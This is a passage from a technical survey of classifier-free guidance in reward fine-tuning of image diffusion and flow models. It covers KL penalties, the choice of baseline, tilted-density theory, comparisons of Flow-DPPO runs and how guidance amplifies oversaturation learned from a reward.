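| VeRL-Omni, Qwen-Image | 4 in the guide's example, 1 by default | Guided when w > 1 | Guided against guided when w > 1 (optional) | Has its own settings |
| Cao and colleagues | 4.5 | Conditional for the reward, guided for the penalty | Guided against guided | 4.5 |
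| Flow-DPPO, FLUX2-9B | 1 or 4 | Conditional at 1, guided at 4 (inferred) | Same as the gradients (inferred) | Apparently as in the rollouts |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | Fed to the network as an input | The network's single prediction | None by default | Fed to the network as an input |

Two pipelines with the same w can still train differently if one passes gradients through both branches and the other through only one. Suppose the reward favours moving the guided velocity in a direction r. At w = 4.5, the gradient pushes the conditional prediction along 4.5·r and the null prediction along −3.5·r. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the two pushes partly cancel. If changing any weight moved both predictions equally, the gradient on the weights would be the same as without guidance, because 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. Blocking gradients at the null branch would make it 4.5 times as large, although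 optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would remove much of the difference.

The cancellation is weaker for parameters that affect the two branches differently. Training through both branches therefore favours changes to the conditional contrast, which guided divergence weights most heavily. VeRL-Omni's guide has no step that blocks the null branch's gradient, so code that follows it as written will train through both branches.

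Some models also rescale the guided prediction. Qwen-Image, for example, scales it to match the size of the conditional prediction. The guided change is then no longer w·d_c − (w − 1)·d_0. Rescaling removes differences in length but not in direction, so the same changes to the two branches can produce a different guided divergence. According to the guide, developers should check for this rescaling before they write the training code.

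### Models with guidance built in

FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs, was trained with guidance distillation to produce a guided prediction in one pass per step. The network takes the guidance scale as an input, like the time or the prompt. The FLUX training code in FastVideo (2025), a video-generation project whose code DanceGRPO builds on, calls the network once with a guidance scale of 3.5 and uses the output directly.

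The divergence for such a model compares

v_tuned(prompt, 3.5) and v_ref(prompt, 3.5)

If the distillation was accurate, the reference's prediction already includes guidance, so this figure behaves more like guided divergence than conditional divergence, even though each model makes a single prediction from the prompt, as it does for conditional divergence. The figure can't be recalculated for another guidance scale, because there are no separate changes d_c and d_0.

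Changing the inputs might recover the two branches. A perfectly distilled network would give the conditional prediction at a scale of 1 and, with an empty prompt, the null prediction at any scale, because the contrast between an empty prompt and itself is zero. But distillation may not have covered either input, and the output could then be almost anything. Reward tuning at a scale of 3.5 could also change the network differently at a scale of 1. The safest figure to report is the divergence at the scale people will use, labelled as distilled.

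VeRL-Omni has separate settings for the two kinds of guidance. `true_cfg_scale` controls guidance that runs the network twice, and its default of 1.0 turns this off. VeRL-Omni's page on Liu and colleagues' method describes `guidance_scale` as the distilled scale, for models that take the scale as an input. A model can therefore be strongly guided even when its configuration file sets `true_cfg_scale` to 1.0.

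If both kinds are active, their effects multiply. Let the distilled network follow a scale s exactly, and use an empty negative prompt. Its prompted prediction is v(null) + s·[v(prompt) − v(null)], and its unprompted one is v(null). Applying true guidance at w to these two gives

v(null) + w·s·[v(prompt) − v(null)]

A true scale of 4 on top of a distilled scale of 3.5 would act like a single scale of 14. This is far above the usual range, though neither setting looks unusual on its own. The distilled network won't follow the formula exactly, especially with an empty prompt.

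The effect of leaving `guidance_scale` unset is also easy to misread. According to the Flow-GRPO page, this disables distilled guidance. According to the integration guide, it "defers to the pipeline", which may have its own default. For a model whose default is 3.5, the run would use no distilled guidance under the first description and a scale of 3.5 under the second.

The name `guidance_scale` can also refer to ordinary guidance. VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.sd3_dpo.diffusers_training_adapter*, which trains Stable Diffusion 3 on preferences between pairs of images, requires a negative prompt whenever `guidance_scale` is above 1. A reader needs to know both the model and the setting's name to tell which kind of guidance was on.

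### How the baseline changes the gain

Choosing a guided or an unguided baseline also changes SD3.5-Medium's reported gain on metrics other than GenEval and PickScore. The table uses the scores that Zheng and colleagues measured for the untuned model and Flow-GRPO's GenEval-tuned version.

| Metric | Untuned, no guidance | Untuned, guided | Tuned model's gain over unguided | Tuned model's gain over guided |
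|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Text rendering | 0.12 | 0.59 | +0.54 | +0.07 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | +2.00 | +0.17 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | +1.64 | +0.21 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | +0.070 | −0.005 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.13 | 5.36 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The sign of the change in the last two rows depends on the baseline. Tuning for GenEval appears to have improved HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score, neither of which was used in training, when the comparison is with the unguided baseline, but it slightly reduced both relative to the guided one. The guided baseline is the right one for judging what the training did, because the tuned model was also sampled with guidance.

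The choice of baseline matters just as much for the trained reward. Flow-GRPO's text-rendering model scores 0.92, a gain of 0.33 over the guided baseline or 0.80 over the unguided one. An unguided baseline is still reasonable for a model that runs without guidance after training, since it shows how much the model's single prediction improved. But a user deciding whether to replace a guided generator needs the guided baseline as well.

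*Flow-DPPO* appears to use unguided baselines. On prompts from the PickScore dataset, it reports that untuned SD3.5-Medium has an HPSv2 score of 0.210 and a CLIP score, which measures the match between image and text, of 0.244. These are close to the 0.204 and 0.237 that Zheng and colleagues found without guidance, and well below the 0.279 and 0.285 they found with it. They used different prompts, so the similarity is only suggestive. *Flow-DPPO* also reports that SD3.5-Medium's score on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, rose from 12.4 to as much as 85.8. If the baselines were unguided, that rise is larger than the gain over the model as people normally run it, with guidance.

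### Flow-DPPO's runs with and without guidance

*Flow-DPPO* provides a rare side-by-side comparison of training with and without guidance. It applies the same five methods to the same base model, FLUX2-klein-base-9B (FLUX2-9B), in both settings, with w = 4 for the guided runs.

The methods differ in how they limit each update. Flow-GRPO clips the probability ratio, and GRPO-Guard first corrects a bias in it. Flow-CPS also clips the ratio but samples with coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), which adds noise without making the image noisier than the schedule intends. Flow-DPPO calculates the KL divergence between the current model and the one that generated the batch. It blocks an update if this divergence is above a threshold and the update would push the models further apart. The fifth method combines this rule with CPS.

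The threshold, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, limits drift within one batch. The KL values in the results measure accumulated divergence from the pretrained model, so they need not fall below the threshold.

The published results have separate columns for single-reward training, multi-reward training and training with guidance. The guided runs optimised only GenEval2, so they should be compared with the single-reward runs. Multi-reward training added CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. The table pairs each guided run with the matching single-reward run and gives KL in thousandths.

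| Method | GenEval2, w = 1 | GenEval2, w = 4 | KL, w = 1 | KL, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 54.6 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 78.8 | 1.07 | 1.63 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 87.4 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 89.0 | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Flow-DPPO + CPS | 92.6 | 91.0 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Compared with the Flow-CPS results in the correct column, guidance raised the score by 6.3 points and the KL more than sixfold. Using the multi-reward column by mistake, where Flow-CPS scored 47.1 with a KL of 1.66, would make guidance appear to have nearly doubled the score while reducing the KL. The multi-reward Flow-CPS run had also collapsed at epoch 480, and its KL comes from the last recorded step.

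The measured KL was higher with guidance for all five methods, by factors from 1.2 to 6.3. Flow-GRPO's score fell by 30 points, while the scores of Flow-DPPO and Flow-CPS improved, so a larger divergence did not reliably come with a higher reward, even on the same model and task.

Guidance also reversed one ranking. Under CPS without guidance, the KL of Flow-DPPO's version rose above that of Flow-CPS after about epoch 500 and ended nearly three times as high. With guidance, it ended at little more than half that of Flow-CPS. Anyone claiming that one of these methods stays closer to the original model therefore has to specify whether guidance was on.

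The guided and unguided runs produced different models, so the factors of 1.2 to 6.3 can't be attributed to the effect of guidance on the measurement alone. Suppose that guided training changed the conditional branch as much as unguided training did, that the null branch changed by the same amount, and that the noisy images made no difference. At w = 4, the guided KL would then be 25 − 24·cos θ times the conditional KL, where θ is the angle between the two branches' changes. The observed factors would require cosines between about 0.78 and 0.99, meaning that the two branches changed in largely the same direction.

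Another explanation is that guided training changed the weights less. If only the conditional branch had moved, the guided KL would be 16 times the conditional one for the same change, so a factor of 1.8, as for Flow-GRPO, would mean a much smaller change. Measuring the conditional divergence of the guided runs would distinguish between these explanations, and would require only comparing each final model with the original, with no new training.

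The guided runs also lack a clear starting score. Untuned FLUX2-9B scores 25.4, probably without guidance. The results don't include the effect of guidance alone on GenEval2, so it is unclear from the final scores how much the guided runs learned.

### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are most reliable between methods in the same column that use the same sampler. With guidance, Flow-DPPO ended with less than half of Flow-GRPO's KL (0.51 against 1.36) and a much higher score. Both used the same base model, guidance scale and noise formula, so the KL difference reflects the trained models and the noisy images they produced, not a difference in how KL was measured.

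Comparisons between samplers are less precise because the KL formulas for CPS and Flow-GRPO weight velocity changes differently. With 14 equal steps and the noise setting of 0.8 that these runs used, the CPS weight is about 1.2 to 1.5 times the Flow-GRPO weight from the second step to the seventh. This difference could account for much of a 30% gap between two samplers, but it is too small to explain Flow-CPS's sixfold rise, which compares CPS with itself. Earlier work on CPS also left out the division by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a step, so its divergence figures are on a different scale.

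The choice of steps can matter more. The runs in *Flow-DPPO* added noise at only three steps, chosen at random from the first half of denoising. On a deterministic step the KL is infinite unless the two predictions are identical, so the reported values must come from the noisy steps. Flow-GRPO's original set-up adds noise at all ten steps. If the steps are equal in size and the velocity change is constant in size, averaging over all ten would give a KL about 6.6 times as high as averaging over the first five, because late steps count much more heavily in the KL.

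The published values are also too small to be full KL divergences. For unguided Flow-GRPO, 0.00077 per step over 14 steps adds up to about 0.011. By Pinsker's inequality, two samplers with that total KL can differ in average score by at most 100·√(KL/2), or about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But the GenEval2 score rose by 59 points, which would require a total KL of at least 0.7.

Late steps missing from the average could explain part of the shortfall, but most of it more likely arises because the code averages the squared differences over all the values in the compressed image, whereas the formula sums them. A 512-pixel image in SD3.5-Medium has 65,536 such values (64 × 64 × 16). Averaging therefore divides the KL by 65,536, and β must be larger by the same factor to keep the same penalty. Readers can't compare a paper's KL or β with those of other papers unless it states whether it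 sums or averages.

The effect of the coefficient β also depends on the units of the reward. Flow-GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group before weighing it against the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a β of 0.04 has the same effect as 0.002 applied to the raw reward. As training makes the rewards within a group more similar, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same β permits more divergence for each point of raw reward.

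This makes it risky to rank penalties by their published coefficients. Flow-GRPO used 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. *Flow-DPPO* reports that 10⁻³ reduced early reward hacking and improved the final GenEval2 score in an ablation on FLUX2-9B with several rewards. Cao and colleagues used 10⁻⁴. Flow-GRPO's 0.04 is 40 and 400 times these last two values, but its penalty was not necessarily that much stronger, because the methods also differ in their rewards, noise, loss functions and handling of guidance. DiffusionNFT's β, set to 1 or 0.1, is not a penalty weight. Its inverse sets how far each update moves in the direction the reward favours, so a smaller β makes training more aggressive.

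KL values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same base model, image resolution, sampler, noise level and set of measured steps, and both sum or both average over the image. The values must also come from the same kind of prediction, whether conditional, guided at the same w, or distilled at the same input scale. Comparing β values requires all of these conditions as well as the same reward scaling and loss. When a paper omits these details, readers can still use its KL values to rank the methods within its own experiments, but the absolute values mean little elsewhere.

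## What distribution a guided model samples from

A guided KL is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution guided sampling draws from. That distribution depends partly on how much noise the sampler adds. The usual formula, which treats guidance as a reward for matching the prompt, is exact in some special cases but not in general. Under that formula, guidance at w = 4.5 multiplies a learned reward by 4.5 if tuning has changed only the conditional branch.

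### Guidance as an implicit reward

Let p(x|prompt) be the distribution of images from the conditional branch alone, and p(x) the distribution from the null branch alone. On the usual reading, guided sampling draws an image x with probability proportional to

p(x|prompt)·p(prompt|x)^(w − 1)

Here p(prompt|x) is the probability that the prompt belongs to the image. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x|prompt)/p(x), so the two branches together act as a classifier. At w = 1 this factor has no effect. If two images are equally likely under the conditional branch but p(prompt|x) is twice as large for one of them, guidance at w = 4.5 makes that image 2^3.5, or about 11, times as likely as the other. Researchers call this reweighting tilting, and its result a tilted density.

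The formula comes from the score, which is the gradient of the log of a density and points towards more probable images. A flow model's velocity converts into a score:

score = −[x_t + (1 − t)·v]/t

Multiplying densities adds their scores. Guidance adds the two velocities with weights w and −(w − 1), which sum to one, so the guided velocity converts into the score of p(x_t|prompt)^w·p(x_t)^(1 − w). This is the tilted density of the noisy images. The finished images need not follow the corresponding tilted density, although *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) states that they do. Floros and colleagues say only that guidance targets tilted distributions, and add that its actual dynamics are subtler.

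The tilted density is also the optimum of a KL-penalised reward-tuning problem with reference p(x|prompt), reward log p(prompt|x) and KL coefficient 1/(w − 1). This coefficient is 1 at w = 2 and 0.29 at w = 4.5, so stronger guidance corresponds to a weaker penalty. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this shared form to treat guidance and reward tuning together. Uehara and colleagues likewise count classifier guidance, an older method that steers with a separate classifier, as a form of reward fine-tuning.

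The implicit reward measures how recognisable the prompt is in the image, not the image's quality. Under the tilted density, its average never falls as w rises. When Cao and colleagues scored untuned SD3.5-Medium with HPSv3, a model of human preference, the score rose from −0.76 without guidance to 7.46 at w = 2 and 9.96 at w = 4.5, but only to 10.04 at w = 6.

### How guidance multiplies a learned reward

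Suppose that tuning has multiplied the conditional branch's density by exp(r_c/β) and the null branch's by exp(r_0/β). Then r_c and r_0 are the rewards that the two branches have absorbed. Training need not have reached its optimum for this to make sense, because r_c and r_0 can be defined as β times the log of the ratio between the new density and the old one. Substituting both into the tilted density multiplies it by

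exp{[w·r_c − (w − 1)·r_0]/β}

If the null branch has not changed, r_0 is zero and the exponent is w·r_c/β, so the effective KL coefficient is β/w. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an image's probability relative to another's by 2.7 without guidance and by 90 at w = 4.5. If both branches have learned the same reward, the exponent is r_c/β and guidance does not amplify the reward. If the null branch has learned half as much of the reward as the conditional branch, r_c/β is multiplied by 2.75 at w = 4.5.

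Guidance should amplify a prompt-specific reward, such as one for correct counting, more than a general preference for warm colours, because r_0 depends only on the image, whereas r_c can also depend on the prompt.

A one-dimensional example makes the difference concrete. Let each "image" be a single number. The conditional branch draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the null branch from one with mean 0 and variance 1. At w = 4.5 the tilted density has mean 4.5 and variance 1. Now let a reward shift the mean of a tuned branch by 0.5:

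| Branches tuned | Conditional mean | Null mean | Guided mean, w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Conditional only | 1.5 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

When only the conditional branch has changed, guidance increases a shift of 0.5 to 2.25. The KL between the tuned and original distributions rises from 0.125 without guidance to 2.53 with it, a factor of w², as in the velocity calculation. When both branches have changed, the shift stays at 0.5 under guidance and the KL at 0.125.

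### Why guided sampling misses the tilted density

A real guided sampler with perfect predictions would reproduce the numbers in that table, because the two branches' distributions differ only in their means. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) work out a case where the variances differ. The null distribution has variance 2, the conditional distribution has variance 1, and both have mean 0. The tilted density has variance 2/(w + 1). A deterministic guided sampler produces samples with variance 2^(1 − w), and the standard stochastic sampler, which corresponds to a = √2 in Flow-GRPO's notation, produces samples with variance (2 − 2^(2 − 2w))/(2w − 1).

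| w | Tilted density | Standard stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

All three agree without guidance. At w = 4.5, the deterministic sampler's variance is about a quarter of the tilted density's. The tilted density would only be that narrow at w = 21.6.

The mismatch arises because the order of tilting and adding noise matters. Tilting the clean distributions at w = 4.5 and then adding noise of variance 1 gives a distribution with variance 1.36, while adding the noise before tilting gives 0.92. To end at the tilted density, a sampler would need the score of the tilted-then-noised distribution at every noise level, but guidance supplies the score of the noised-then-tilted one.

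One noisy image could have come from many clean images. To reach the tilted density, the sampler would have to raise the classifier probability p(prompt|x) to the power w for each clean image x and then average. Guidance averages the probabilities first and then raises the average to the power w. The two results are equal at w = 1 but generally differ when w is larger.

In Bradley and Nakkiran's second example, the null distribution has two well-separated clusters, and the prompt corresponds to one of them. Every number in that cluster already matches the prompt almost perfectly, so tilting hardly changes the conditional distribution. Guidance still shifts samples away from the cluster's centre, and with the deterministic sampler their distribution is lopsided. This happens because the clusters overlap at high noise, so guidance pushes samples away from the other cluster, and the later steps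 do not fully undo that push.

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain that each guided step of the standard stochastic sampler at scale w is equivalent to an unguided deterministic step followed by a small correction. The correction is one step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher density and would eventually settle into a chosen distribution. Here that distribution is the noisy tilted density at scale 2w − 1, so the scale is 8 when w = 4.5. In the first example, a tilted density at scale 8 has variance 0.22, but the sampler only gets the variance down to 0.25 because one correction per step is too few for the walk to settle.

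Methods that steer with an external reward model can also fail to sample from their intended tilted density. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) study a common shortcut that replaces the average over possible clean images with a few samples, often just one. Their example uses Gaussian data and a reward that falls with squared distance from a target point. When the reward weight times the data variance is 1, the correct density has its mean two-thirds of the way from the data mean to the target and a third of the original variance. With the one-sample shortcut, the mean lands about 8% past the target and the variance is 14% of the original.

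*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) describes a framework that samples exactly from certain families of target distributions by attaching weights to the samples, which ordinary guidance does not do.

The size of the error in real image generators is unknown. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the deterministic and stochastic versions of guidance appear to behave similarly in practice. In a one-dimensional test with three clusters, the two versions behaved more alike when the clusters overlapped more. They found no general formula for the distribution that guided sampling produces, and suggest that a tractable one may not exist.

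The error also affects the effective coefficient β/w. Take their first example at w = 4.5 and add a reward proportional to x, strong enough to move the conditional mean from 0 to 0.5. The same reward moves the null mean to 1, because the null distribution has twice the variance. Solving the guided samplers' equations gives these shifts in the guided mean:

| Distribution | Only the conditional branch tuned | Both branches tuned |
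|---|---|---|
| Tilted density | +0.82 | +0.18 |
| Standard stochastic sampler | +0.96 | +0.04 |
| Deterministic sampler | +1.14 | −0.14 |

When only the conditional branch has learned the reward, guidance enlarges the shift in all three rows, so β/w at least predicts the right direction. When both branches have learned it, the deterministic sampler shifts samples toward lower reward. This happens because the null branch has the larger shift at high noise, so guidance pushes samples away from the reward there, and the later steps do not fully compensate. β/w is therefore a useful warning about amplification but not a reliable estimate of its size.

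### Links to policy improvement and alignment

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply the tilted reading to tasks in which a diffusion model generates actions. For tasks with a learned value function, they label each recorded action by whether it is at least as good as the policy's average, and train one network both with and without the label. They prove that multiplying a policy by any non-negative function that rises with an action's advantage cannot lower the expected return. On the tilted reading, the guidance scale is the exponent on that function and plays the role of 1/β in KL-penalised training. One trained network can therefore cover a range of penalty strengths, whereas other methods would need a training run for each.

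The proof by Frans and colleagues concerns the tilted policy, not the distribution that a guided sampler draws from. With a yes-or-no label, the function that multiplies the policy is either 0 or 1, so raising it to any positive power w leaves it unchanged. The tilted policy is therefore the same at every w above zero, yet they found that changing w could still improve performance. One possible explanation comes from Bradley and Nakkiran's two-cluster example, where guidance moves the samples even though tilting barely changes the target. Errors in the trained network could also contribute.

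Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MCLR*, link guidance to alignment training without assuming that guided samples follow the tilted density, an assumption they call incorrect. They consider an objective that rewards a model for denoising images of the requested class well and penalises it for denoising images of other classes well. The objective weights each noisy image from another class by its density under the requested class divided by its density over all classes, so images that could easily be mistaken for the requested class count most. With these weights, the guided score is the objective's unique minimiser. This result holds at each noise level separately, so it does not establish which finished images the sampler will produce.

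They also tried training towards a density of the tilted form. They adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected examples, so that its ideal solution was such a density. On the image generator EDM2-L, they measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better:

| EDM2-L, 512-pixel ImageNet | Distance to real images |
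|---|---|
| Original model, no guidance | 67.70 |
| Trained towards the tilted form | 51.92 |
| Trained with MCLR, their unweighted objective | 42.50 |
| Original model with guidance | 39.86 |

The model trained towards the tilted form closed only a little over half of the gap to guidance. This result is weak evidence against the tilted interpretation, because the training used approximate likelihoods and the model may not have reached the ideal solution.

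### Stochastic samplers under guidance

When Flow-GRPO makes its sampler stochastic, the added noise spreads the samples out, and an extra drift along the score pulls them back towards denser regions. The two effects cancel exactly if the score belongs to the distribution that the samples follow at that moment. A flow model outputs a velocity, and the sampler calculates the score from it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives the general formula for this conversion. This method therefore assumes that the velocity and the score belong to the same distribution, which is true of an exact model without guidance.

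Under guidance, the score calculated from the velocity is that of the noisy tilted density, but the samples moved by that velocity follow a different distribution. At the end of the deterministic run in Bradley and Nakkiran's first example, with w = 4.5, the samples have variance 0.088, so their true score is −11.3·x. The calculated score is −2.75·x, about a quarter as strong. The added noise therefore spreads the samples faster than the drift pulls them together.

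The amount of noise therefore changes the distribution the guided sampler produces. In the same example, the final variance is 0.09 with no noise, 0.16 at Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7, 0.20 at a = 1 and 0.25 at a = √2. It approaches the tilted density's 0.36 only as the noise grows without limit. Without guidance, the variance is 1 at every setting. A pipeline that trains on noisy guided rollouts and then generates images deterministically samples from a different distribution than the one it tuned.

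Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, name this as a limitation of their own method and of reinforcement learning for flow models. They train a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and use its output as the reward, with Adjoint Matching as the training algorithm. They report that guidance typically disrupts the structure that lets a flow switch between deterministic and stochastic samplers, and that using guidance during training often caused instability.

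Their gains were also smaller when they applied guidance after training. They compared four trained generators with the originals in four feature spaces. With a tuned penalty weight, the trained models were closer to real images in all 16 comparisons without guidance and in 14 with the best guidance scale. They attribute the smaller gains to current training algorithms not fitting well with guidance. Guidance had already brought the original models much closer to real images, and having less left to improve may also explain part of the difference.

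Guided training can be stable, as the guided runs in *Flow-DPPO* show. Those runs compute the likelihood of each recorded step under the Gaussian that the sampler used, so their updates do not require the velocity and score to match. Adjoint Matching relies more on that match, which may explain the difference in stability.

### What a KL between guided samplers still measures

The KL between two guided sampling chains is well defined, and is an upper bound on the divergence between their finished images, even though neither chain ends at the tilted density. It compares the Gaussians from which the two samplers draw their steps. It therefore measures the divergence between the samplers as they were run, not a KL to the tilted density or between two tilted densities.

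Cao and colleagues avoid the false premise in a similar way. They define the implicit reward as the penalty coefficient times the log of the ratio of two probabilities for a finished image, the guided original model's over the unguided one's. A KL penalty towards the guided model is then exactly equivalent to a KL penalty towards the unguided model plus this reward, whatever distribution guidance produces. However, the reward is no longer simply proportional to log p(prompt|x), and it is hard to calculate for a particular image.

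To test whether this implicit reward helps, they compared their guided text-rendering model with one trained without guidance on a mixture of the text reward and PickScore. Both used w = 4.5 at evaluation. The guided model scored higher on ImageReward, 0.79 against 0.58. However, their model trained without guidance or PickScore beat both, so the mixed reward was a poor benchmark. The comparison does not establish that the guided reference acts as a useful preference reward.

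With guidance, even a correctly calculated chain KL from noisy training rollouts does not limit how far tuning has moved a deterministic sampler's images. In the Gaussian example with only the conditional branch tuned, the KL between the tuned and original chains at a = √2 and w = 4.5 is 2.53. This is an upper bound on the KL between the chains' finished samples, which is 1.83. When the same two models are sampled deterministically, the KL between their finished samples is 7.4, while the KL between the corresponding tilted densities is 0.92. Without guidance, the chain KL and both finished-sample KLs would all be 0.125.

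## How high guidance amplifies saturation learned from a reward

High guidance and reward tuning can each, on its own, give images excessive colour, contrast or texture. When a tuned model runs with guidance, the two effects can multiply. At w = 4.5, a colour bias that tuning added only to the conditional branch becomes 4.5 times as large in the guided prediction. This follows from the guidance formula, but none of the experiments below isolates it in a real image generator.

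### Why guidance alone oversaturates

At every step of sampling, the velocity implies a guess at the finished picture, the clean estimate:

clean estimate = x_t − t·v

Let D_c be the conditional branch's clean estimate and D_0 the null branch's. Guidance combines them as it combines velocities:

D_w = D_c + (w − 1)·(D_c − D_0)

If the prompt asks for a red car, D_c is redder than D_0, and guidance overshoots D_c, making the estimate redder still.

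Each step moves the noisy image a fraction Δt/t of the way to the guided estimate, and the next prediction starts from there. The earlier one-dimensional example, in which the conditional branch's numbers average 1 and the null branch's average 0, shows how the overshoot builds up. The table follows the average sample at w = 4.5:

| Time t | Conditional clean estimate | Added by guidance | Guided clean estimate |
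|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 1.00 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.46 | 0.04 | 4.50 |

Near the end of sampling, guidance adds almost nothing, but the overshoot remains. The sample contains little noise by then, so the conditional branch keeps the sample's high value as part of the image and predicts 4.46 even without guidance.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split the difference D_c − D_0 into a part parallel to D_c and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part points the same way as D_c, adding it multiplies D_c by

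1 + (w − 1)·(length of parallel part / length of D_c)

This pushes values towards their extremes, like turning up the contrast on a screen. If the parallel part is 5% as long as D_c, the factor is 1.18 at w = 4.5 and 1.7 at w = 15. In their sample images, guidance with only the parallel part increased saturation and barely improved quality, while the orthogonal part alone improved quality without oversaturating.

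*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that the parallel part made up 50–60% of the difference's length in autoguidance, a variant that replaces the null branch with a weaker model. Removing the parallel part raised the highest usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3. Images were still oversaturated at higher scales, so the parallel part was not the only cause.

Adaptive projected guidance (APG), the remedy that Sadat and colleagues propose, shrinks the parallel part. It also caps the length of each guidance update and subtracts a share of earlier updates. They measured saturation as the average of the saturation channel in the HSV colour system, and contrast as the standard deviation of the greyscale pixel values:

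| Model | w | Saturation, ordinary guidance | Saturation, APG | Contrast, ordinary guidance | Contrast, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

FID improved in all three cases. Sadat and colleagues credit the projection, the step that shrinks the parallel part, with most of the reduction in saturation. Their ablation on EDM2 only partly supports this, because without the projection, the other two components still lowered saturation by 0.09, to 0.37, out of a total reduction of 0.13.

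Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace oversaturation to low spatial frequencies, meaning broad areas of colour and brightness. When they removed the fine detail from both branches' predictions, the images still oversaturated. They relieved the saturation by setting the low-frequency signal to zero wherever it changed least from step to step. Doing so where it changed most did not help and sometimes ruined the image. They argue that small pushes in a constant direction add up, whereas fluctuating pushes cancel out. This fits the parallel account, since a push along D_c keeps making bright areas brighter and dark areas darker.

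Their remedy, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency signal in the guidance term where that signal changes slowly. They measured these saturation levels on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Guidance method | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| APG | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LF-CFG | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

On Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, APG did slightly better than LF-CFG (0.36 against 0.37). LF-CFG treats a location as slowly changing if its rate of change is less than one standard deviation above the average. If the rates follow a normal distribution, this covers about 84% of locations, not the 66.7% that Song and Lai estimate. LF-CFG therefore weakens low-frequency guidance almost everywhere, so its success is weak evidence that slowly changing areas are the cause.

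Saini, Gupta and Bovik (2025) argue in *Rectified-CFG++ for Flow Based Models* that flow models are especially vulnerable because their deterministic samplers lack the stabilising effect of added noise. Their sampler takes half a step along the conditional velocity, measures the conditional contrast there and adds a multiple of it to the original conditional velocity. This still pushes past the conditional prediction, as ordinary guidance does, although they describe it as interpolation. Any advantage must come from the half-step or from the changing weight, which can start at zero and grow as the noise falls. In the one-dimensional example, most of the overshoot arises early, which suggests why a low initial weight could help.

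### Why some rewards favour colour and texture

Preference models learn from people's choices, and people often choose colourful pictures. *Guidance Matters* gives this as one reason why HPSv2 and ImageReward scores keep rising when guidance is too strong. Another reason is that stronger guidance makes images match their prompts better, which also raises the scores, so colour doesn't fully account for a higher score at a higher w.

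The bias differs between reward models. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) examined inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, trained on preferences constructed with different reward models. HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, complex compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim lighting, few details and muted colours. PickScore worked better for BrushNet, whose images were already vibrant, and HPSv2 worked better for FLUX.1 Fill, whose images were plain. Combining several reward models gave results in between.

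Checking a tuned model with a different reward model may not reveal the bias. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that a model trained on HPSv2's choices also beat most competitors on other public reward models, and suggested that those reward models share some of HPSv2's biases.

A better reward model may reduce the saturation a generator learns. *HPSv3* (2025) compared generators tuned on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and the preference model it introduced, HPSv3. The generator tuned on HPSv3 had more natural colour saturation, smoother lighting and fewer artifacts. The new model's developers made this comparison by eye, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of colour.

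Excess texture may have a different cause. Some tuning methods pass the reward model's gradient straight into the generator, which can then learn to make small changes to the image that raise the score without improving the picture. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) measured how far a small, worst-case change to an image could lower its HPSv2 score. As they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, greater sensitivity to such changes correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward hacking typically produces images with little diversity and overly saturated textures.

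### When guidance multiplies the learned bias

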